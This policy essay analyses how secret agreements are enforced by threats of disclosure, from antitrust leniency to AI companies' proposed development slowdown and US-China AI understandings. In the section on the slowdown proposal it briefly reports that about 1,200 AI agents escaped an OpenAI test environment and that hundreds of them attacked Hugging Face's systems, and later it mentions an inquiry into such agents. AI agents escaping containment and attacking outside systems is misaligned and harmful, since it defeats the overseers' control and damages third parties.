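In most cartel experiments, participants could avoid the competitive outcome only by discussing prices illegally. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *From overt to tacit collusion*, removed this restriction and reported that leniency had an adverse effect, as participants moved from explicit agreements to tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without talking. Tacit collusion involves no promise, so a member has little to report or threaten with.

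### Evidence from real cartels

Competition authorities often judge leniency programmes by the number of cases they bring in. Graeme Samuel, when he chaired Australia's competition authority, credited its immunity policy with exposing about one possible cartel a month. But detected cartels could also rise because there are more cartels to detect, and a programme that deterred every cartel would receive no reports.

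Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of deterrence, such as changes in how many cartels authorities detect and how long those cartels had lasted. Using such methods, Miller found in 2009 that the American reform of 1993 had probably reduced the number of cartels. In the same year, Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced its programme in 1996. His data ended in 2003, too early to test an important revision of the European rules. The two results may therefore depend more on the details of each programme than on leniency in general.

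Cartels have not disappeared. In 2013, twenty years after the American reform, the United States brought fifty new criminal antitrust cases, most of them for price-fixing. In October 2021, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that only someone with "a very hopeful view of human nature" would think cartels were nearly gone (quoted in Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*, 2023).

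None of these figures measures how often one cartel member makes another comply by threatening to report. If the threat works, nobody reports and the cartel stays hidden. If it fails, the authority receives an immunity application that may look like any other, since the applicant has little reason to mention that it first tried to enforce the cartel.

### From students to companies and governments

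Participants in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment risked a few euros, while companies risk large fines and claims for damages, and their managers may go to prison. The fine in the experiment was also the same however long a cartel had lasted, whereas a real company's liability grows with its illegal profits. The 29% of victims who paid €1 to punish a cheat are therefore evidence that some people want to punish cheating, but we can't use that figure to estimate how many company boards would act on the same motive.

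Any of a company's employees may also report the cartel first. Since 1994, managers in the United States have been able to apply for leniency separately from their company. In a model by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey, which Spagnolo summarises, rewards for employees who report force a colluding company to pay each informed employee to stay silent. A company that wants to threaten its partners with disclosure must therefore first make sure that its own employees do not report the cartel.

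Usually, no authority can grant a government immunity for revealing a secret agreement. Israel would have exposed itself by publishing the Protocol of Sèvres, so its position was similar to that of the laboratory victims who faced fines without an offer of leniency. Austria-Hungary, which had little to lose at home from publishing Izvolsky's letters, was closer to a cartel member offered leniency.

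## Confidential agreements among AI companies

Unlike builders who rig a tender, AI companies that agreed to slow down so that safety research could catch up might believe they were serving the public. Competition law could still treat their agreement much like a cartel. If they kept it secret, each company would know something damaging about the others. Press coverage and legal commentary on the 2026 debate about slowing AI development do not appear to document any such pact, or any AI company threatening to expose another for breaking one. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a secret pact that its members honored would leave little trace.

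### What the companies already keep confidential

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people who misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. It described the agreement but did not publish the full text, so outsiders cannot tell what happens, if anything, to a member that withholds information.

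A member would gain little by threatening to reveal this agreement because its existence and purpose are already public. The member could put more pressure on an uncooperative partner by withholding its own information in return.

Companies also let outsiders test unreleased models in confidence. In August 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. Private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, have similar access to some models. Evaluators may learn a great deal that a company would rather hide, but they can't easily threaten to disclose it. An evaluator that published one company's secrets would lose its access and alarm its other clients, just as Belmar would frighten other governments by publishing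 Arda's letter.

### The proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he gave two reasons. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which was shortening the time between generations of models. Second, in July about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

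Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its systems, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can break into software unaided at a certain success rate would have to pass set safety checks before its developer could train it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Later, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. A company can admit evaluators without a deal with its rivals, but common limits would require competitors to agree about their products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as admitting that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging"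 and need government support.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk qualified his support by adding that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

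Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the body's reported name and said it was modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A government agency oversees FINRA, but the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

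By the end of November Amodei was asking for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, summarises his second essay, in which he suggested that Congress require independent audits, embedded evaluators and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Axios reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

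### The class action

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated largely through Amodei's essay and the replies to it, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They also point to a statement, signed in July by senior employees of several AI companies, that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

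The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for rules or an exemption. But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The alleged agreement was public, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, so it is not an example of a secret commitment. The allegation may also be hard to prove, because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily promised one another anything. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to slow it.

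The suit's current status is unclear. The September reports describe only the filing, and the companies did not immediately comment. Axios's early December survey of the debate does not mention the case. If the suit gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, they may learn whether the executives also made private arrangements.

### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

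The companies have taken different positions. In his first essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between AI companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Yet Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. According to a thinly sourced account by Mills (2026), *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a much narrower bill in July to exempt AI companies that share information about threats.

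Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, suspects the companies of trying to keep out smaller rivals. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any AI company with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Two former officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

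The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies discuss. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. According to the Mondaq commentary, this is a useful precedent for sharing model vulnerabilities or reports of misuse, but a less useful one for talks about release dates, investment in training or the pace of development.

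Holland & Knight explains why those talks are riskier. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors without examining their effects, including "naked" output restrictions, whose only purpose is to limit production. They judge other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If a court treated a promise to slow development as a naked output restriction, the companies' safety motives would probably not be a defense. The companies would face less legal risk if they invested together in safety research but each set its own development timetable. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

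Other commentators think the companies exaggerate the obstacle. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of unnamed antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but many would welcome guidance. One said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision, doubted that the antitrust agencies may lawfully trade off competition against safety at all. At least one thought that explicit coordination requires an exemption or guidance. These answers mostly concern cooperation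 that the authorities would know about, and a secret agreement on when to train a model would have far fewer defenders.

### A hypothetical secret delay

Suppose two AI companies, Kestrel and Plover, secretly agree not to begin their next large training runs before 1 July. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. The chief executives exchange signed notes, and Plover warns that it will reveal the agreement if Kestrel starts early. Kestrel is the promisor and Plover is the holder.

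In this example, Kestrel would gain $600 million by starting early and lose $1,000 million if the agreement came out. The chance that regulators and customers would believe a disclosure is 0.8. If Kestrel waits, the chance of exposure is 0.1. If it starts early, Plover reveals the agreement with probability 8/9 unless someone else has already exposed it, so the total chance of exposure is 0.9. The table shows the simple model's results, in millions of dollars, for this case and four variations.

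| Case | Additional expected loss from a breach | Does Kestrel wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 × (0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000) = 640 | Yes |
| Plover notices only half of all breaches | 0.8 × (0.5 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000) = 320 | No |
| Leak risk rises to 0.4 | 0.8 × (0.933 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000) ≈ 427 | No |
| Exposure after a breach costs only 800 | 0.8 × (0.9 × 800 − 0.1 × 1,000) = 496 | No |
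| All three changes | 0.8 × (0.667 × 800 − 0.4 × 1,000) ≈ 107 | No |

Even in the starting case, Kestrel would start early if doing so were worth more than $640 million, which it easily could be. A head start brings customers and investors, and if each model helps to build the next, an early lead may grow. Kestrel may also fear falling behind a third company that never promised to wait. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that AI companies could form a counterpart to the oil producers' cartel, because technology executives are so competitive and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one. On the other hand, Kestrel's executives may fear what an insufficiently tested model could do. They would then gain less from a breach, and might wait even without a threat from Plover.

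Plover would also struggle to notice a breach. Musk's distinction between research and public release shows why. Kestrel could start training a model in April and delay its launch until a date that wouldn't raise suspicion. Plover might hear of chip purchases or staffing changes, but these have other explanations. Kestrel could also call the work an experiment or an update to an older model. The signed notes would prove that the companies had made an agreement, but not that Kestrel had broken it. If Plover guessed wrong, it would expose a partner that had kept its word.

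Joint legal liability weakens the threat further. Under American law, competitors can commit an offence by making an illegal agreement, even if they never carry it out. Kestrel would therefore face prosecutors whether or not it had waited. Its customers, however, would have a weaker claim if Kestrel had secretly gone ahead, because they might have received the new model sooner, so the exposure loss falls to 800 in the fourth row. Plover, which kept its promise, could face angrier customers than Kestrel. Employees and safety campaigners might resent the breach more than the agreement, but they cannot impose fines or damages. Plover's warning might also break blackmail laws.

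Leniency could make Plover's threat more believable by sparing the first company to report, but American leniency is meant for criminal cartels. If a court judged the agreed delay by weighing its benefits and harms, the case would normally be civil, and immunity from prosecution would help Plover little. If the agreement was criminal, Kestrel could use leniency too. It could start training, report the agreement before Plover noticed, and keep its head start. A cheating bidder that reports can lose its contract, but nobody would order Kestrel to give up what its model had learned. Applicants must also leave the illegal agreement, so Kestrel would have a legal reason to stop waiting.

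The prospect of immunity can also remove each company's assurance that the other will stay silent. Suppose the delay is worth 200 to Plover, exposure by someone else would cost it 1,000, and reporting first would end the agreement and cost it 100 in damages to its own customers. At a leak risk of 0.1, silence is worth 200 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 120, so Plover does not report. At a leak risk of 0.4, silence is worth 200 − 320 = −120, which is worse than losing 100 by reporting, so Plover should report even if Kestrel has kept its promise. A cautious company would not have joined at that risk, but the risk could rise later, for example when customers sue and demand documents. Under the American rule on prompt reporting, neither company could safely wait until then to seek immunity.

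Many people could leak the agreement. Kestrel's engineers would notice that an expensive cluster of chips was idle with no run scheduled, and some would ask why. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei's second essay confirmed part of this. If employees tell reporters about their own company's models, they may also reveal a secret agreement with a competitor.

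Investigators could also find it. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, says that the FTC had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for weeks before disclosing the inquiry on 30 September, and that it planned to demand documents and testimony from executives and METR. The inquiry concerned AI agents that had got out of control, but an official looking for records of such an incident might come across the notes.

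Whistleblower laws affect the threat in different ways. The federal Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 forbids employers to punish workers who report criminal antitrust offences to the government or to a supervisor. It raises the risk of a leak whether or not Kestrel waited. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A secret, hurried training run might qualify, but a deliberate delay hardly would, so SB 53 could make exposure somewhat more likely after a breach than after compliance. This would help Plover only a little, because the law mainly protects employees who work on serious safety risks, and they would be reporting the danger rather than the broken promise.

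### OpenAI's exit agreements

Disclosure has changed the conduct of at least one AI company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, had refused to sign and expected to lose his.

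Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

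The documents made it hard for OpenAI to treat the clause as a minor oversight. Their audience included people OpenAI needed, both current employees, who would one day leave themselves, and recruits, who could choose another employer. OpenAI could also fix the problem at little loss to itself by giving up a power it said it had never used. Kestrel would have no such remedy after an exposure, because it could not undo the offence of making the agreement.

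Another difference is that Piper and her sources published to make OpenAI abandon secret terms, whereas Plover wants Kestrel to carry them out. They did not offer to stay silent if OpenAI behaved better, and OpenAI changed its conduct only after the secret was out, when it could still limit the damage. A threat to disclose has to influence a company before the disclosure, while the company can still hope that nobody will speak. The episode is therefore better evidence that exposure hurts a company than that threatening exposure works. It also shows that such secrets are hard to keep, since former OpenAI employees talked even though some thought they could lose a fortune by doing so.

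### Published commitments

Kestrel could simply announce that it will not begin training before 1 July. Amodei did this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), disclosing voluntary steps at Anthropic that included a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model. A company needs no rival's consent to make this decision alone, and even the plaintiffs in the class action accept that it may do so. Because the commitment is public, customers, staff and journalists can complain if the company breaks it, and nobody can threaten to disclose it.

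But a rival may use the delay to overtake it, and outsiders still cannot see the training run. Companies also decide what to publish about themselves. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Publicity also does not remove the legal risk if several companies make similar announcements, as the September lawsuit shows.

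A joint public commitment can also be very weak. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. AI Central noted that the accord's 308 words included no deadlines or penalties. The government has since added dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord still has no penalty for failing to hire one.

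### Government review

Kestrel and Plover could instead describe their plan to the authorities before acting on it. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured these procedures because they would reassure companies while setting limits. Officials could, for instance, approve joint safety tests but reject a shared date for training. Threatening to tell the Justice Department would then no longer frighten Kestrel, but Plover would not need that threat, because the companies would have agreed only to what they could defend openly.

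A favourable letter would not fully protect the companies, because customers and state authorities could still sue. The Mondaq commentary notes that agency guidance governs only the agencies' own decisions, although courts may find it persuasive. Holland & Knight says that existing laws for joint research ventures also offer only partial protection. The agencies might take too long for a company that must decide within weeks whether to start a training run. One of the Chamber's experts also openly doubted that the present agencies would do the job well. Trump's rejection of the September calls for regulation is another discouraging sign. Congress could protect a slowdown more fully by passing an exemption, but it would have to guard against companies using safety as an excuse to restrict competition.

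### Confidential reports to an evaluator or regulator

An embedded evaluator could solve Plover's problem of proof by watching the training run from inside Kestrel. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks and see their internal data. Kestrel and Plover could each tell a regulator when it intended to train, without promising each other anything, and an evaluator could report either company if it started early. Reporting to a regulator or evaluator would also protect trade secrets better than publication. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), though hostile to the plan, summarises a provision in Amodei's second essay under which companies would give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it.

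So far the evaluators have less access than the companies promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but says that neither has delivered fully employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Hot Air alleges that the likely evaluators have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The piece is polemical, but its concern is reasonable because an evaluator that depends on a company for money or access may hesitate to report that company.

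Evaluators who work at several companies could create legal problems if they pass one company's training plans to another, because competitors can make an illegal agreement through an intermediary as well as directly. An evaluator also cannot promise a company complete secrecy if the FTC can compel the evaluator to testify.

An evaluator also needs to report to someone who can act. If it tells only Kestrel's board, the board may decide to continue training. If it tells Plover, the two companies are back to threatening each other. Amodei now wants Congress to create a regulator with the power to block training. Such a regulator could order Kestrel to stop before the run finished, which Plover could not do by publishing the notes.

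## Confidential understandings between states on AI

No regulator can order both the United States and China to stop a training run, so any agreement between them on AI depends on what each can find out about the other and how each can respond. In 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also described an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI.

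### What Washington and Beijing have announced

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on the dialogue in New York on 20 September. The next day Bessent told CNBC that it would include an "incident line". Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents or non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Beijing was slower to confirm the line. When a reporter asked on 24 September whether China had agreed to it, a foreign ministry spokesman pointed to earlier statements and suggested asking the responsible department, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制*.

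By 26 September both governments had published the results of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for incidents (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two points. China's commerce ministry added that the two sides had already held a first session as part of their trade talks (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

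President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the understanding on military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) in The Epoch Times. The Chinese account was more general. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) summarises Xinhua's report, in which Xi called for more communication so that AI always stays under human control. The summary does not mention a promise about military decisions.

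| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Next exchange by November | Next round in November | What it should produce |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Name of the technology | Both agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American term | Whether the term covers all AI |
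| Human control | Humans involved in any military decision; no autonomous "major military actions" | AI should always remain under human control | What counts as major, how much involvement is enough and who would check |

China's position on the name comes from a foreign ministry reply in Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The gaps in the terms matter more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. An analyst quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块* expected this to be the hard part, because it is often impossible to tell quickly whether a government, an individual or an accident caused an AI incident. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how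 the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent's wording also leaves room for dispute, since a drone that chose its own target might break a rule about "any military decisions" but not one about "major military actions".

These gaps are not evidence of a secret annex, because leaders often announce an understanding before their officials have worked out what it means, and accounts of the same meeting often differ. After the two presidents met in May, for example, the White House mentioned rare earths, but China's main statement did not name them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that without agencies able to test models and follow up, support from the leaders produces only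 "a channel rather than a process".

Either government can complain in public if the other breaks these understandings, so neither needs a disclosure threat to enforce them. But the complaint would be weak while the terms are so vague. If Washington accused Beijing of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, Beijing could answer that it had never described the understanding as Bessent did.

### A hypothetical secret limit

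In a hypothetical example, the United States and China secretly agree not to train any military AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation before January 2030. Each government is both a promisor and a holder. No public evidence indicates that such an agreement exists.

In the United States, Congress would probably react most strongly to disclosure. On the day the September summit ended, four senators from both parties proposed keeping certain Chinese components for AI data centres out of sensitive government systems (Lianhe Zaobao). Democrats had criticised the summit and warned against selling China more advanced chips (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*). Trump had said publicly that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If he had secretly agreed to a limit, he would lose more from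 exposure because of that remark. Allies such as Japan, which rely on American military strength, might ask what else he had promised.

Xi faces no opposition party or independent press, but he still has audiences at home and abroad. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many authoritarian leaders answer to an elite that can remove them, which makes their public threats about as believable as those of democracies. She made an exception for regimes in which one person controls the elite. Specialists disagree about how far Xi controls China's elite. Chinese generals might resent a limit they had not approved. Foreign governments would probably mind China breaking the promise more than making it, because China has repeatedly called for human control of AI.

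In the simple model, suppose that each government would gain 10 by breaking the limit and that audiences would believe a disclosure with probability 0.8. After a breach, the other side publishes the secret with probability 0.6 if it is not already public. The American government would lose 40 from exposure and the Chinese government 15, whether or not they had complied. American secrets also leak more often.

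| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leak risk | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of exposure after a breach | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Additional expected loss from a breach | 14.4 | 6.8 |
| Expected loss from exposure despite compliance | 8.0 | 0.6 |

With these numbers, the United States keeps its promise and China does not, but the American government also risks much more by making the promise at all. A free press can make a government either easier or harder to hold to a secret promise. If the American leak risk rises to 0.5, a breach adds only 9.6 to the expected loss, and the United States breaks its promise too. It also breaks its promise if Congress dislikes the limit so much that it would partly forgive a breach. For example, if the American loss after a breach falls to 25 and the leak risk stays at 0.25, a breach adds only 6 to the expected loss.

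The inequality also affects who can make a believable threat. Both governments made the same promise, so either one would also expose itself by publishing. Washington would expect to lose 0.8 × 40 = 32 by revealing a Chinese breach, while Beijing would expect to lose only 12 by revealing an American one. Washington would therefore probably publish less often than the table assumes, and China would have even less to fear. An American president could try to limit the damage by showing that he had kept his word, but his critics would ask why he had trusted Beijing.

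The figure of 15 for China is a guess that outsiders have no good way to check. Losing the support of his generals could hurt a Chinese leader more than losing a few Senate votes would hurt an American president. But an American negotiator who does not know how much exposure would hurt Beijing should not rely on the threat of it to enforce a promise.

The two governments, like Kestrel's executives, might keep to the limit without any threat if they feared the consequences of unlimited programmes. In July, a participant in an event published as Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said the two governments' dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

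### A change of government

The limit would outlast the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. A successor could disown the promise, as Ford's White House did with Nixon's letters to Thieu. A successor who had campaigned against concessions to China could also publish the secret limit to embarrass his predecessor, and cancel it at the same time. Beijing would then suffer an exposure loss even though it had complied and the president who made the promise had stayed silent. An American assurance of silence is therefore hard to believe beyond the next election.

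Congress can change sooner. The Shenzhen meeting followed midterm elections in which Trump's party suffered setbacks. A Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) thought the result had not changed Trump's approach to China. The result may still affect whether an understanding stays secret, because committees under new leadership can demand documents that their predecessors did not ask for.

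China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi may still be in power in 2030. Washington could therefore expect the same leader to be accountable for the promise throughout, but it would know little about how a successor would treat the promise if Xi were suddenly replaced.

### Proving a breach without revealing the source

A signed text, like the notes that Kestrel and Plover exchanged, would prove that a state made a promise but not that it broke it. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show what its chips are computing. The best evidence of a breach might be an intercepted message or a report from an engineer inside the programme. Publishing either could reveal how it was obtained, and China could then change its codes or arrest the engineer.

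The holder may therefore lose an intelligence source by disclosing the agreement, in addition to exposing itself and facing retaliation. In the example, Washington already expects to lose 32 by revealing the agreement. If it would also lose a source worth 15 to it, it gains from disclosure only if the benefit exceeds 47. It could protect the source by publishing a vaguer accusation, but fewer people would believe it.

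The incident channel would not solve this problem. Washington could use it to ask privately about a suspicious training run, which might clear up a misunderstanding. But presenting its evidence would reveal the source to the government that could do that source the most harm.

### What an American president must tell Congress

American law also limits how secret such an agreement can be. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after senators discovered that earlier administrations had made secret commitments abroad. The act required the executive to report international agreements other than treaties, but only if they were binding. Two months later, Nixon began sending Thieu letters that promised retaliation. Ford later argued that these letters were not binding, which implied that nobody had been required to report them.

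Congress closed much of this gap with a December 2022 amendment that took effect in September 2023. At least once a month, the State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of agreements concluded in the previous month. The duty also covers a non-binding instrument if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee makes a written request for it. Side letters count as part of the text, and officials must put oral agreements in writing.

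Even classified agreements must be reported to Congress, which receives the text under rules that protect it. The department must publish most unclassified texts within 120 days. The act is therefore stricter in one respect than Article 102 of the UN Charter, since a government that keeps a treaty from the UN mainly loses the right to invoke it there.

The amendment does not cover non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This matters for military AI because if the Pentagon agreed to the hypothetical limit as a non-binding arrangement, it might never reach the foreign affairs committees, whereas a binding agreement on the same subject would have to. It is also unclear whether the act applies to the Shenzhen understanding. If the two presidents only expressed the same opinion in conversation, the State Department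 could conclude that there was no instrument to report.

Reporting the hypothetical limit to Congress raises the risk of a leak, because more people know about the limit. But it also makes exposure less harmful to the president, who can answer that he told Congress as the law requires. Both effects weaken a Chinese threat to publish.

A president who hides from Congress an agreement he is legally required to report gives Beijing more leverage over him, because disclosure would also reveal that he broke American law. Beijing could use that leverage to help enforce the agreed limit, but also to demand something else. Xi has no comparable problem, since China's legislature has no opposition that could use a disclosure against him.

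### Telling inspectors instead of the public

A government with sensitive evidence of a breach can show it to an international organisation in confidence. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that states often want to reveal that others are breaking international rules, but hold back to protect their intelligence sources. In their account, an organisation can solve this problem if it can keep secrets, check the evidence and act on it. This arrangement deliberately keeps the audience small, while Yarhi-Milo's theory depends on the damage that a wide audience can do.

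Carnegie and Carson's evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from the agency. The IAEA then became more willing to use intelligence from its member states and better at protecting it. Carnegie and Carson collected data on disclosures to the agency and examined the known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that these changes led states to share more intelligence, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

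North Korea's case shows that disclosing evidence can persuade an international body to act without securing compliance. In February 1993 the IAEA's board, meeting in private, saw American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The photographs persuaded the board to demand access, but it could not make North Korea open the sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

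The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret than the rise in sharing. The reforms came soon after the Cold War ended, and several governments gave up nuclear programmes in those years for their own reasons. The agency also gained stronger inspection rights in 1997. Better protection of intelligence may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

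Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that confidential disclosure also gives influence to the states with the most intelligence. These states choose which violations to report, and an accused government may be unable to examine the evidence against it. An organisation with its own experts can limit abuse of this influence. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. A newspaper given the same documents might have found it harder to establish that they were forged.

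For the hypothetical limit on training, Washington could show its evidence to such an organisation without telling Congress or the Chinese public. It would then suffer the loss of 32 from exposure only if the organisation leaked. But AI has no equivalent of the IAEA with the right to enter data centres. The IAEA is also an imperfect model because its inspections mainly constrain states without nuclear weapons, whereas an organisation for AI would have to inspect the two strongest powers. Both would also have to tell it what they had secretly promised.

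### Signals and closed options

A government can also try to make its restraint believable before anyone accuses it of a breach. The 2026 paper *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses two ways to do this. A government can send costly signals, which would not be worthwhile for a government planning to cheat, or it can foreclose options by giving up the ability to do what it has promised not to do.

In the example, the United States could send a costly signal by cancelling a large military data centre that it would need only for a forbidden training run. It would give up an option by dismantling the centre or by fitting its chips with controls it could not remove alone. Either step could reassure Beijing even if it had no document to publish. Dismantling is the stronger measure because a government that cancels a project can restart it after an election.

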